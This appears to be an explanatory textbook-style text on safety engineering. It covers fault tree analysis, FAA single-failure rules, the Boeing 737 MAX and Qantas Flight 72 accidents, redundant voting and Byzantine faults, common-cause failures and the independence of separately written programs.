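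### Starting from the accident

Fault tree analysis runs the other way. The analyst writes the accident at the top and breaks it down into causes, which join at logic gates. Under an AND gate, all the causes must occur together. Under an OR gate, any one of them is enough. For the tank, the tree is:

- **Tank overflows** (AND)
  - Normal control does not stop the flow (OR)
    - gauge sticks low, *G*
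    - controller freezes, *C*
    - inlet valve sticks open, *V*
  - High-level protection does not stop the flow (OR)
    - switch fails, *S*
    - relay fails, *R*
    - inlet valve sticks open, *V*

A *cut set* is a combination of failures that causes the accident. It is *minimal* if removing any member would prevent the accident. To find the minimal cut sets, the analyst can write OR as addition and AND as multiplication:

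$$(G + C + V)(S + R + V) = V + GS + GR + CS + CR$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives nine combinations, five of which contain *V*. Since *V* alone causes an overflow, the analyst drops combinations that pair it with another failure, such as "gauge sticks and valve sticks". Five minimal cut sets remain, four with two members and one containing only *V*. A minimal cut set with one member is a single point of failure.

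The valve appears in both branches under the top AND gate, so the tank is less well protected than the gate makes it look. Suppose that each of the five failures has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring during a filling, independently of the others. Each branch then fails about 3 times in 1,000. Multiplying the two branches' probabilities as if the branches were independent gives 9 overflows per million fillings. The correct figure, calculated from the cut sets, is about 1,004 per million, and the valve accounts for 1,000 of those.

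A better gauge would hardly change this figure. But if the switch stopped the pump instead of closing the valve, *V* would no longer appear in the second branch, and the tree would have nine minimal cut sets with two members each and none with one. If the pump's stopping circuit were as reliable as the other parts, the estimate of 9 per million would be correct.

A fault tree contains only the causes that someone thought to include. AECL's 1983 fault tree for the Therac-25, for example, left out programming faults. An FMEA can fill some of these gaps by supplying failures for the bottom of the tree, and the tree in turn shows where an obscure failure mode could do the most damage. Neither method proves that the failures in a cut set are independent. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so the analysis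 must also consider shared causes such as a common power supply.

### Severity classes and the one-in-a-billion figure

The main US rule on single points of failure in airliners is the federal aviation regulation 14 CFR 25.1309. The FAA revised it in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect that September. The manufacturer first considers what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped or malfunctioned. It then assigns each resulting *failure condition* a severity class, which determines how often the condition is allowed to occur.

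| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | On the order of 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew, possibly injuries | On the order of 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | On the order of 1 in 10 million |
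| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | On the order of 1 in a billion |

The regulation sets these limits in words, such as "extremely improbable" for the last class, and the numbers come from the FAA's guidance. A fifth class, for failures with no effect on safety, has no limit.

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to the Concorde. In the 1960s, Britain's aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It concluded that an aircraft's systems together should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or less than one occurrence in a billion hours. The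 numbers are a convention rather than a measured limit of acceptable risk, and the FAA, which adopted the approach in 1982, has kept them because the aircraft built this way have been acceptably safe.

### Why a low probability does not excuse a single failure

The rule requires that each catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and that none result from a single failure. A manufacturer cannot meet the second requirement by calculating that a part will fail only once in 10 billion hours. The FAA tells manufacturers to assume that any single element fails during any one flight, "regardless of its probability", and to design the aircraft so that no catastrophe follows.

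One reason not to rely on a single part, even one calculated to fail only once in a billion hours, is that nobody can check the calculation. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to fly a billion hours. The FAA also warns that data on component failure rates are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates. Two independent parts that each fail about once in 30,000 hours would both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, and engineers can check the 30,000-hour rate against service records. The estimate then depends on the two parts being independent, which engineers have to examine separately.

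The FAA says it dropped the ban from the general rule by mistake in 1970. Manufacturers kept following it, and the ban became explicit in the rule for flight controls that same year. The 2024 revision restored it to the general rule.

There are a few exceptions. Manufacturers may ignore a failure mode if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it would not occur, but the FAA does not let them use probabilities to argue this. They may also ignore a single failure that is catastrophic only in conditions that are extremely remote.

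The rules are looser for some protective systems because they matter only when something else has already gone wrong. The FAA estimates the chance of a cargo compartment fire at about 4 in 100 million flights, so losing the fire-suppression system is harmless on almost every flight. A single failure is allowed to disable that system if the system meets the standards for a major failure condition.

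Other exceptions exist because another rule covers the problem. For example, one such rule says that a single brake failure must not more than double the stopping distance. The FAA treats jammed flight controls more strictly. Manufacturers had generally been unable to show that jams were extremely improbable, so they must now assume that a jam happens and show that the aircraft can still land safely. They may leave out only jams that happen just before touchdown, and only if they have minimised the risk as far as practical.

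A strong mechanical part can still be a single point of failure. The FAA says that for most structural parts of a system, passing fatigue and damage tests is not enough to assume they will never fail, because they can fail for other reasons. In January 2000, the jackscrew assembly that moved the horizontal stabiliser of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 failed in flight, and all 88 people on board died. The assembly had worn down because mechanics had not lubricated it enough.

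Even a design without single points of failure can be one failure away from an accident if it contains a latent fault. The FAA's proposal for the new rule, also titled *System Safety Assessments*, describes how a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off in 1991 with an undetected contaminated valve in a thrust reverser, a device that slows the aircraft after landing. A short circuit then deployed the reverser in flight, and 223 people died. The FAA later ordered a third lock on the reverser, so that three failures would have to coincide instead of two. The new rule limits the risk from pairs of failures in which one is latent.

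### Nuclear plants and medical equipment

Nuclear regulators apply a similar test to the systems that protect a reactor. Under the US *single-failure criterion*, these systems must still work if any one component fails, and several failures with the same cause count as one failure. Designers must assume that this failure occurs in addition to an accident. For emergency cooling, they assume that a coolant pipe breaks, the plant loses either its outside or its on-site power supply, and one further component fails. In practice, the plant needs at least two cooling systems, each able to cool the reactor alone.

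The single-failure criterion does not cover several independent failures, or an operator error in addition to the assumed failure. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and reduced it, and part of the core melted.

The international standard for medical electrical equipment, IEC 60601-1, requires a device to be safe in normal use and in a *single-fault condition*, in which one protective measure is defective or one abnormal condition is present. A broken earth wire is a typical example. The test engineer disconnects it and measures how much current could leak through the patient. For parts that may touch the heart directly, the limit is 10 microamperes in normal use and 50 with a single fault. The standard allows a fault to reduce the safety margin, as long as the remaining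 risk is acceptable.

It also accepts a single protective measure if its chance of failing is negligible, as with reinforced insulation or a support built to carry many times its load. The rule for aircraft systems is stricter and does not let manufacturers rely on a low probability of failure. The difference makes some sense, because a hospital can usually disconnect a faulty device, but a crew cannot leave an aircraft in flight.

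### The Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor at a time

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, decades after the ban on single points of failure had become standard practice. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and tests showed that the engines tended to push the nose up at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

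The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how it worked. MCAS moved the stabiliser if the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the sensor in use showed too high an angle. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels. If the reading was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

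During the safety assessment, Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not, and classed the result as "major". It assumed that pilots would recognise the stabiliser's movement at once and counter it with the normal controls. If the movement continued, it assumed they would follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes turning off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions.

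Boeing tested its classification with pilots in a simulator. Engineers moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would have but did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the pilots had to deal only with the moving stabiliser. On the real aircraft, a sensor that read too high also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and produced messages that the captain's and first officer's airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator again, but the classification did not change.

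Boeing had also intended every MAX to warn pilots more directly, by displaying the message "AOA DISAGREE" when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed. Because of a software mistake, the message worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which about 80 percent of the aircraft lacked. Boeing's engineers discovered the mistake in 2017, but the company decided that it did not affect safety and left the correction for a later software update.

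### Two crashes and a redesign

In October 2018, mechanics fitted a repaired angle-of-attack sensor to the left side of a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. The sensor was 21 degrees out of calibration, according to AVweb's *Lion Air*, and investigators could not determine whether anyone had tested it properly after installation. On the next flight the stick shaker ran the whole time and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew turned off the stabiliser motor, adjusted the stabiliser by hand and landed safely. The captain reported the airspeed and altitude messages but not the problem with the stabiliser.

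The following morning, 29 October, another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta on Lion Air Flight 610. Soon after they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew brought it back up, and this cycle repeated more than 20 times in the last six minutes. They did not fully counter the last few nose-down movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died.

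Indonesia's final report named nine contributing factors, according to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). One was the missing disagreement message, which could have helped mechanics find the badly calibrated sensor after the previous flight. The Phnom Penh Post reported that the investigators also criticised MCAS for depending on a single sensor and noted that neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS.

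Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to update the flight manual with a description of the effects of a faulty sensor and instructions for pilots to turn off the stabiliser motor and leave it off. MCAS stayed the same, so protection against a faulty sensor still depended on the pilots.

Shortly after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, its left sensor suddenly showed an angle 59 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down twice. The crew discussed the cutout switches and, according to the flight data, apparently used them. But the stabiliser was still set for nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on their control columns to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, the stabiliser responded to two brief commands from the pilots' switches, which suggests that its motor was on again. Five seconds later MCAS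 pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX. In the redesign the FAA approved in November 2020, the flight computers compare both sensors and turn MCAS off for the rest of the flight if the readings differ too much. MCAS can also activate only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the control column. The disagreement message now works on every MAX. The computers can't identify the faulty sensor with only two to compare, but they don't need to, because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS.

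### Where the analysis failed

Boeing had analysed the possibility that MCAS could activate by mistake, but it underestimated the severity and classed the failure as major. The general ban on single failures covers only catastrophic failure conditions, so this classification allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor. A separate rule for flight controls required the aircraft to remain safe after any single failure, but MCAS appeared to satisfy that rule too because of Boeing's assumptions about the pilots.

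In a fault tree, Boeing's reasoning would appear as a cut set with two members, a sensor that reads too high and a crew that fails to respond correctly. But the first failure made the second more likely, because the faulty sensor also caused the stick shaker and the conflicting messages. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect the pilots. One of the three crews landed safely, so the fault did not make a crash inevitable. However, none of the three responded as Boeing had assumed, and two of the flights crashed, so relying on the crew's response provided almost no protection.

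The starting point of the analysis also mattered. Boeing told the NTSB that its simulator tests had examined how pilots respond to an unwanted activation, whatever its cause. An analysis that started from a sensor failure would have listed the moving stabiliser, the stick shaker and the false airspeed and altitude warnings together. Engineers could then have tested how pilots respond to that combination in the simulator.

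The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, spoke of a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX and what its crews faced. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to assess significant changes to an airliner design using realistic pilot response times. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA tells manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a problem and can act in time, and to consider what happens if they act late or not at all. The FAA still allows manufacturers to assume that crews will respond correctly if the signs are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, because it does not consider it feasible to calculate how often crews make mistakes. The severity class can therefore still depend on a judgement about pilots. If that judgement is too optimistic, the ban on single failures may again not apply where it should.

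## Redundant channels, comparison and voting

The redesigned 737 MAX compares two sensors and turns MCAS off if they disagree. This is a simple use of *redundancy*, having more than one way to perform the same function. Engineers call each way a *channel*, which can be a single sensor or a whole chain of sensor, computer and output. How well a system copes with a faulty channel depends largely on how many channels it has.

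Suppose a vessel has one thermometer, and it shows 300 degrees. Either the vessel is at 300 degrees or the thermometer is broken. A control system can reject an impossible reading, but it will accept a plausible wrong one. If a second thermometer shows 350 degrees, something is wrong, but the system cannot determine which reading is correct. It has to stop, or hand over to a person or a backup.

If a third thermometer also shows 300, the system can discard the 350, because one thermometer is more likely to fail than two are to fail in the same way. Engineers call this *voting*. The system now has only two working thermometers, so it cannot resolve the next disagreement.

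The Space Shuttle's requirements reflected this limit. Several identical computers did the same flight-critical work. Sklaroff explains in *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* that the system had to catch every failure in a flight-critical function while more than two computers were running, but only as many as it could with two left. The computers voted against each other, and a grid of 25 lights showed the crew which had voted against which. According to Johnson's *Space Shuttle General Purpose Computer (GPC) Case Study*, a computer that received two or more votes against it lit its own yellow light and cancelled its votes against the others.

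### Stopping safely or carrying on

Two channels are often enough for a machine that has a safe state. When the channels disagree, a factory press can stop and a radiation machine can turn off its beam, and the only consequence is an interruption. A nuclear reactor can shut down too, but its fuel keeps producing heat, so the cooling has to continue. The plant therefore needs one system that can stop the reaction and a cooling system that must keep working.

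Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris explain in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that a system that moves an aircraft's control surfaces by electrical signals must not send wrong signals and must also stay available. These requirements conflict, because a system that shut down at every possible fault would rarely send a wrong signal but would often leave the pilots without controls.

Not every aircraft system has to meet both demands equally. Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001) contrast functions whose loss gives the crew a manageable amount of extra work with the flight controls of the Airbus A320, certified in 1988. Electrical signals control all of the A320's control surfaces, and its designers meant the system to be available under all circumstances.

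### How much a third channel helps

Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, calculated the benefit of voting for computers that nobody could repair during a mission. Let $R$ be the probability that one channel works throughout the mission. Assume that the three channels fail independently and that the voter, the part that picks the majority value, never fails. The system works if all three channels work, which has probability $R^3$, or if exactly two do. There are three ways to choose the failed channel, so the second case has probability $3R^2(1-R)$. Together,

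$$R^3 + 3R^2(1-R) = 3R^2 - 2R^3.$$

If three channels each have a reliability of 0.99, a system that takes their majority vote has a reliability of 0.9997. The chance of failure drops from 1 in 100 for a single channel to about 3 in 10,000. But if each channel has a reliability of only 0.4, the system's reliability is 0.352, which is worse than a single channel's. The break-even point is 0.5. Below it, voting lowers reliability because at least two of the three channels will probably fail.

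Even a good channel's probability of surviving the mission falls below 0.5 if the mission is long enough. With a constant failure rate, this happens after about 69 percent of the channel's average life. Without repairs, the average life of three voted channels is one-sixth shorter than that of a single channel. Voting is most useful on missions much shorter than a channel's average life, or where technicians replace a failed channel promptly.

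A real voter can also fail, which makes it a single point of failure. If its reliability is 0.999, the system's reliability is $0.999 \times 0.9997$, or about 0.9987. The system is still much more reliable than one channel, but the voter now accounts for roughly three-quarters of its failures.

Lyons and Vanderkulk triplicated the voter as well. They divided the computer into modules, made three copies of each, and put a voter in front of every copy. If one voter fails, only one copy receives a wrong input, and the voters at the next stage outvote that copy. In their example, a computer without redundancy has a 37 percent chance of completing its mission. Dividing it into 67 triplicated modules raises the chance to 95 percent, using about 3.2 times the original hardware. The best possible result, almost 99 percent, requires about 1,000 modules and six times the original hardware, half of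 it voters. With more modules than that, failures of the extra voters would make the computer less reliable.

The channels eventually have to act on something physical, such as a rudder or a valve. Three level sensors would not keep a storage tank from overfilling if its only inlet valve stuck open.

### Missed trips and false trips

A protective system can fail by not shutting the plant down when it should (a *missed trip*) or by shutting it down for no reason (a *false trip*). Designers can make one of these failures less likely, while making the other more likely, by choosing how many channels must signal a shutdown. In a *one-out-of-two* system, a signal from either channel trips the plant, while a *two-out-of-two* system requires a signal from both.

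Let $p$ be the chance that a channel misses a real demand, and $s$ the chance that it develops a false trip signal that lasts until the next inspection. Both are small, and the channels are independent. A one-out-of-two system misses a demand only if both channels miss it, which has probability $p^2$, but either channel can cause a false trip, which has probability about $2s$. A two-out-of-two system trips only if both channels signal, so it misses a demand with probability about $2p$ and trips falsely with probability $s^2$. A two-out-of-three system misses a demand or trips falsely only if at least two channels fail in the same way. There are three possible pairs, so the probabilities are about $3p^2$ and $3s^2$. The last two columns show the results for $p = s = 0.01$.

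| Arrangement | Missed trip | False trip | Missed, example | False, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | $p$ | $s$ | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| One-out-of-two | $p^2$ | $2s$ | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 100 |
| Two-out-of-two | $2p$ | $s^2$ | 2 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two-out-of-three | $3p^2$ | $3s^2$ | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |

One-out-of-two voting gives the best protection against missed trips and suits machines that can stop with little loss. Two-out-of-two voting suits systems where an unwanted action is the main danger, such as a thrust reverser that could deploy in flight.

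Process plants often choose two-out-of-three voting because they need to avoid both missed demands and false trips. A false trip interrupts production and can be dangerous, since shutting down and restarting a large plant puts it through unusual conditions. Frequent false trips also tempt operators to bypass the protection. Two-out-of-three is three times as likely to miss a demand as one-out-of-two, but in the example it has less than a sixtieth as many false trips.

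A third channel also helps with maintenance, because technicians can take one channel out of service and leave the other two working. The remaining pair operates as one-out-of-two if technicians treat the missing channel as tripped, or as two-out-of-two if they ignore it. Many reactors have a fourth channel to keep two-out-of-three protection during this work.

All these figures assume that failures are independent. If the three sensors share a design fault, the chance of a missed trip may be much closer to $p$ than to $3p^2$.

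### Faults that send different values to different receivers

Voting also relies on every voter receiving the same values. A faulty part can send different values to different receivers, which engineers call a *Byzantine fault*. For example, if a weak electrical signal lies between the levels for 0 and 1, one receiver may read it as 0 and another as 1.

Byzantine faults take their name from a puzzle that Lamport, Shostak and Pease used to analyse them in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and they can all communicate only by messenger. Some of them, possibly including the commander, are traitors who may send any message to anyone. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the commander's order.

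Three participants cannot solve this if one is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", but Lieutenant 2 reports having received "retreat". There are two possibilities:

- Lieutenant 2 is lying. The commander is loyal, so Lieutenant 1 has to attack.
- The commander is the traitor and sent the two lieutenants different orders.

Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who receives "retreat" has to retreat. If the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant therefore attacks while the other retreats.

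Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes the order on to the other two, then follows the majority of the three values received, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each of the others still has two copies of the true order. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal and receive the same three values, so they make the same decision.

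Tolerating $f$ traitors takes at least $3f + 1$ participants, or four for one traitor and seven for two. If a smaller group could do it, three generals could solve the three-person case by each simulating a third of that group, but that case is impossible to solve. Ordinary majority voting needs only $2f + 1$ channels, but it assumes that all voters receive the same values.

Lamport and colleagues also show that the same bound applies to approximate agreement, where the lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of each other. This matters for sensors, whose readings rarely match exactly. The bound disappears if the messages carry signatures that nobody can forge. A lieutenant then can't misreport the commander's order, and a commander who signs two different orders leaves proof of it.

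Byzantine faults occur in real systems. Driscoll, Hall and colleagues described cases in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (2003) and wrote that misconceptions about these faults were still common. One series of incidents nearly caused a major type of airliner with electrical flight controls to be grounded, according to a summary by RVS, a research group in Bielefeld, Germany.

A Byzantine fault also interrupted preparations for a Space Shuttle flight. On 13 May 2008, during fuelling for mission STS-124, one of the Shuttle's four computers disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed with the rest, and the countdown had to stop. During troubleshooting the remaining two diverged as well, so that no two computers agreed. NASA reports that all four were healthy, so replacing the first one to be outvoted would have removed a working computer.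 The fault was a cracked diode in a box that sent data to them.

The box corresponded to the treacherous commander in the puzzle, and the computers to the loyal lieutenants. In principle, the computers could have stayed in agreement by exchanging the values they had received and applying the same rule to them. This exchange takes time and extra connections, which is one reason designers don't use it for every signal.

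### Command and monitor pairs

A designer can build each computer as a pair of channels that check each other, and provide spare pairs, instead of voting among three computers. Airbus uses this arrangement on the A330, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), an accident report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau.

The A330 has five flight control computers. Each contains a *command* channel and a *monitor* channel, with separate processors, memories and power supplies. The command channel calculates how the control surfaces should move and sends the signals. The monitor channel repeats the calculation and compares the results. If they differ by more than a threshold for longer than a set time, the computer stops performing the affected function and another computer takes over.

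The two channels read the sensors at slightly different moments, so their results differ a little even when both are healthy. The threshold and the delay must be large enough that these differences don't shut down healthy computers, but small enough to limit how long a wrong command can move the aircraft.

Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, so the channels were less likely to contain the same programming mistake. But both teams worked from the same specification, and if that is wrong, the two channels can agree on a dangerous command, as happened on Qantas Flight 72.

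### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. It had three air data units, which supplied the flight control computers with measurements such as airspeed and angle of attack. At 12:40 local time, unit 1 began to send brief wrong values, or spikes. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received a stream of false warnings that the aircraft was stalling or flying too fast.

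Two minutes later the aircraft suddenly pitched nose down. The captain pulled back at once, but the controls did not respond for about two seconds. The dive threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. The captain brought the aircraft back up after it had lost 690 feet. Less than three minutes after the first dive, it dived again, losing 400 feet. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed safely. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

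The other two air data units worked normally throughout the flight. For most measurements, the computers used the median of the three values, which a single wrong value can hardly affect. Angle of attack was an exception because sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When an aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one on the left. Something similar happened on a test flight of the closely related A340 in December 1991, when the computers rejected a correct sensor.

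Airbus therefore changed the algorithm. The new version worked as follows:

1. The computers normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and limited how fast this value could change.
2. If either sensor moved too far from the median of all three, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If a sensor's value stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected its air data unit for the rest of the flight.
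4. Otherwise, when the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the next average without checking it against the median or limiting its change.

Airbus thought 1.2 seconds was the longest the aircraft could safely rely on an old value during a manoeuvre, so the last step ensured that the computers obtained a fresh one. The algorithm could handle a single spike, a sudden lasting change or a slow drift, but not a short spike followed by another that was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ended.

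Before the first dive, the true angle of attack was about 2.3 degrees and the spike showed 50.6. The computers accepted an average of about 26 degrees, whereas a median would have excluded the spike. The aircraft would stall at such an angle, so two protective functions pushed the nose down by moving the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch.

The command and monitor channels detected a difference because they had read the spikes at slightly different times. Computer 1 gave up control of the elevators, but only after it had started the dive, and the computer that took over used the same algorithm. During the second dive, further disagreements switched the system to a simpler mode with one of its two protective functions off. This made the second dive milder and further dives of the same size unlikely.

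### What the investigators found

The ATSB concluded that the faulty air data unit and the flaw in the algorithm together caused the dives. The unit had probably attached the value of one measurement to the label of another, but investigators could not find out what triggered this. They knew of only three such cases in more than 128 million hours of operation, two of them in the same unit.

Airbus's safety assessment had considered a dive caused by a false angle of attack. It identified only one possible cause, two air data units being wrong at the same time, and calculated that this would occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Airbus believed that the algorithm could cope with any failure of a single unit. The unit manufacturer's failure analysis did not mention repeated spikes, and Airbus had never come across them, so nobody had a reason to test for them. According to the ATSB,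 engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically checking how the algorithm responded to all types of input in each mode, especially when it switched between modes.

The ATSB classed the dive as hazardous rather than catastrophic because the loss of the aircraft was very unlikely. One of the two protective functions did not operate at low speed, and the other had a delay close to the ground that would have filtered out short spikes. The dive was the only known case in 28 million flight hours, which met the limit for hazardous conditions of about one per 10 million flight hours. However, a single event is weak evidence for a rate, and is also compatible with a true rate of two per 10 million.

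Within about a week, Airbus told crews to switch off an air data unit that showed the same symptoms. When another Qantas A330 had the same problem that December, its crew switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive. Airbus then removed the 1.2-second hold from the software and added more checks between the three sensors. The new version also stops using a unit's air data for the rest of the flight if it detects repeated swings in that data.

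## Why redundant parts fail together

Two independent channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands fail together once in a million. But if 5 percent of each channel's failures come from a cause that also disables the other, such as a repeated maintenance mistake, both fail about 5 times in 100,000 demands, or about 50 times as often. Engineers call the failure of several redundant parts from one shared cause a *common-cause failure*.

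### The beta factor

The shared fraction of a channel's failures is the *beta factor*, written $\beta$. Fleming introduced it for nuclear plants in *A Reliability Model for Common Mode Failures in Redundant Safety Systems* (1975). If each of two identical channels fails on a given demand with probability $q$, the chance that both fail is approximately

$$\beta q + \big((1-\beta)q\big)^2.$$

The term $\beta q$ covers shared causes, and the squared term covers separate failures that happen to coincide. In the example, shared causes contribute 50 double failures per million demands, and coinciding separate failures contribute 0.9.

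A third identical channel would therefore hardly help, because it shares the same causes of failure. Even if any one of the three could do the job alone, the chance of losing every channel would fall by less than 2 percent, whereas halving $\beta$ would cut it almost in half. The simple formula slightly overstates the risk with three channels, since some shared causes disable two channels and leave the third working. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, corrects for this by halving $\beta$ when one channel out of three is enough. For two-out-of-three voting, it raises $\beta$ by 50 percent because more pairs of channels can fail together.

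Engineers can estimate $\beta$ by working out what fraction of past failures had a shared cause. But good equipment rarely fails, and only a few of its failures are shared. Suppose a company has records of 40 valve failures, 2 of them from shared causes. The best estimate of $\beta$ is 5 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from below 1 percent to about 17 percent. Classifying the failures also takes judgement. If an inspector finds two corroded valves on the same day, someone has to decide whether they are two separate failures or one shared failure.

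When there are too few records to estimate $\beta$, engineers often use a questionnaire. The one in IEC 61508 awards points for measures such as separate cables, different technologies and staff training, then converts the total into a value of $\beta$. This value lies between 0.5 and 5 percent for the electronics that decide when to act, and between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and valves. The points are based on expert opinion, and field data suggest that the resulting values are too low. Hauge and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from oil and gas facilities and found values above 10 percent for most sensors and valves. An assumed value of 2 percent could easily be wrong by a factor of five, and the error carries over almost in full to the final result.

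### Shared causes and how to separate them

The beta factor measures how much channels share but does not identify the causes. Designers have to look for those one by one.

| Shared cause | How it reaches several channels | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Power | One supply feeds them all | Separate supplies and batteries |
| Location | A fire, leak or burst part damages everything nearby | Distance and barriers |
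| Environment | Heat, water or vibration exceeds what identical parts can withstand | Shielding, and parts with different weaknesses |
| Maintenance | Someone repeats the same mistake on each channel | Different people or different days |
| Data | All channels receive the same bad input | Separate sources, and the ability to set a bad input aside |
| Specification | Every design meets the same wrong requirement | Independent review, and a backup that works on another principle |
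| Software | Every copy of a program contains the same fault | Different programs, or a backup without software |

A single fire can disable redundant systems if their cables run close together. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks around some cables and set fire to the foam that sealed the gap. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled all the emergency cooling systems of one reactor, so the operators had to use other pumps to keep the core covered with water. US rules now require protection between the redundant cables needed for a safe shutdown. One option is a wall that can withstand three hours of fire. Another is a gap of 20 feet with nothing flammable in it, together with fire detectors and automatic extinguishers.

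An aircraft has less room to separate redundant parts. In July 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10, United Airlines Flight 232, broke apart over Iowa, and the damage drained all three hydraulic systems, which ran close together in the tail. The pilots steered with the thrust of the other two engines and reached Sioux City, but 112 of the 296 people on board died. To contain such damage, the manufacturer later added a valve that closes off part of one system if the tail loses fluid. The rest of that system keeps its fluid, which leaves the crew some control.

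*Diversity* means using channels that differ in design, so that one cause is less likely to defeat them all. After the 2011 tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi, only one emergency generator could still supply the plant with power. It was air-cooled and stood in a separate building, while most of the others relied on seawater for cooling and many stood in basements. Two other air-cooled generators survived the flood but were useless because the water had ruined the switchgear that connected them to the plant.

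Mechanics can defeat redundancy by making the same mistake on every channel. Before Eastern Air Lines Flight 855 left Miami in May 1983, mechanics replaced an oil-system part on all three engines and left out the small rubber seals each time. All three engines leaked oil over the sea. The crew shut one down early, restarted it after the other two stopped, and landed safely. The usual defence is to stagger such work or have a different mechanic do it on each engine. Airlines that fly twin-engine aircraft far from airports must follow rules of this kind.

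Diverse equipment needs more kinds of spare parts and more training, which create opportunities for new mistakes. It may also protect against fewer faults than it seems to. The Boeing 777's flight computers contain three types of processor and use different compilers, as Yeh describes in *Triple-Triple Redundant 777 Primary Flight Computer* (1996). This guards against a fault in one type of chip or compiler, but not against a fault in the program that all the processors run.

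### Do different programs fail independently?

Copies of a program have the same faults. In the 1970s researchers proposed having separate teams write programs from the same specification, then choosing the result by a vote among the programs' outputs. They called this *N-version programming*. Its benefit depends on how often different teams' programs fail on the same inputs.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared the answers with those of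 a carefully tested reference program.

Most versions were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect joint failures on only about 130 inputs. The difference is too large to plausibly be chance.

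The programmers had not all made the same mistake. Some of the joint failures came from different faults in different parts of the code, but those faults tended to affect the same awkward inputs, such as three points that lay almost on a straight line. Eckhardt and Lee had already explained why this should happen in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input $x$, a measure of how difficult that input is. If two teams work without any contact, the chance that both versions fail on a random input is

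$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$
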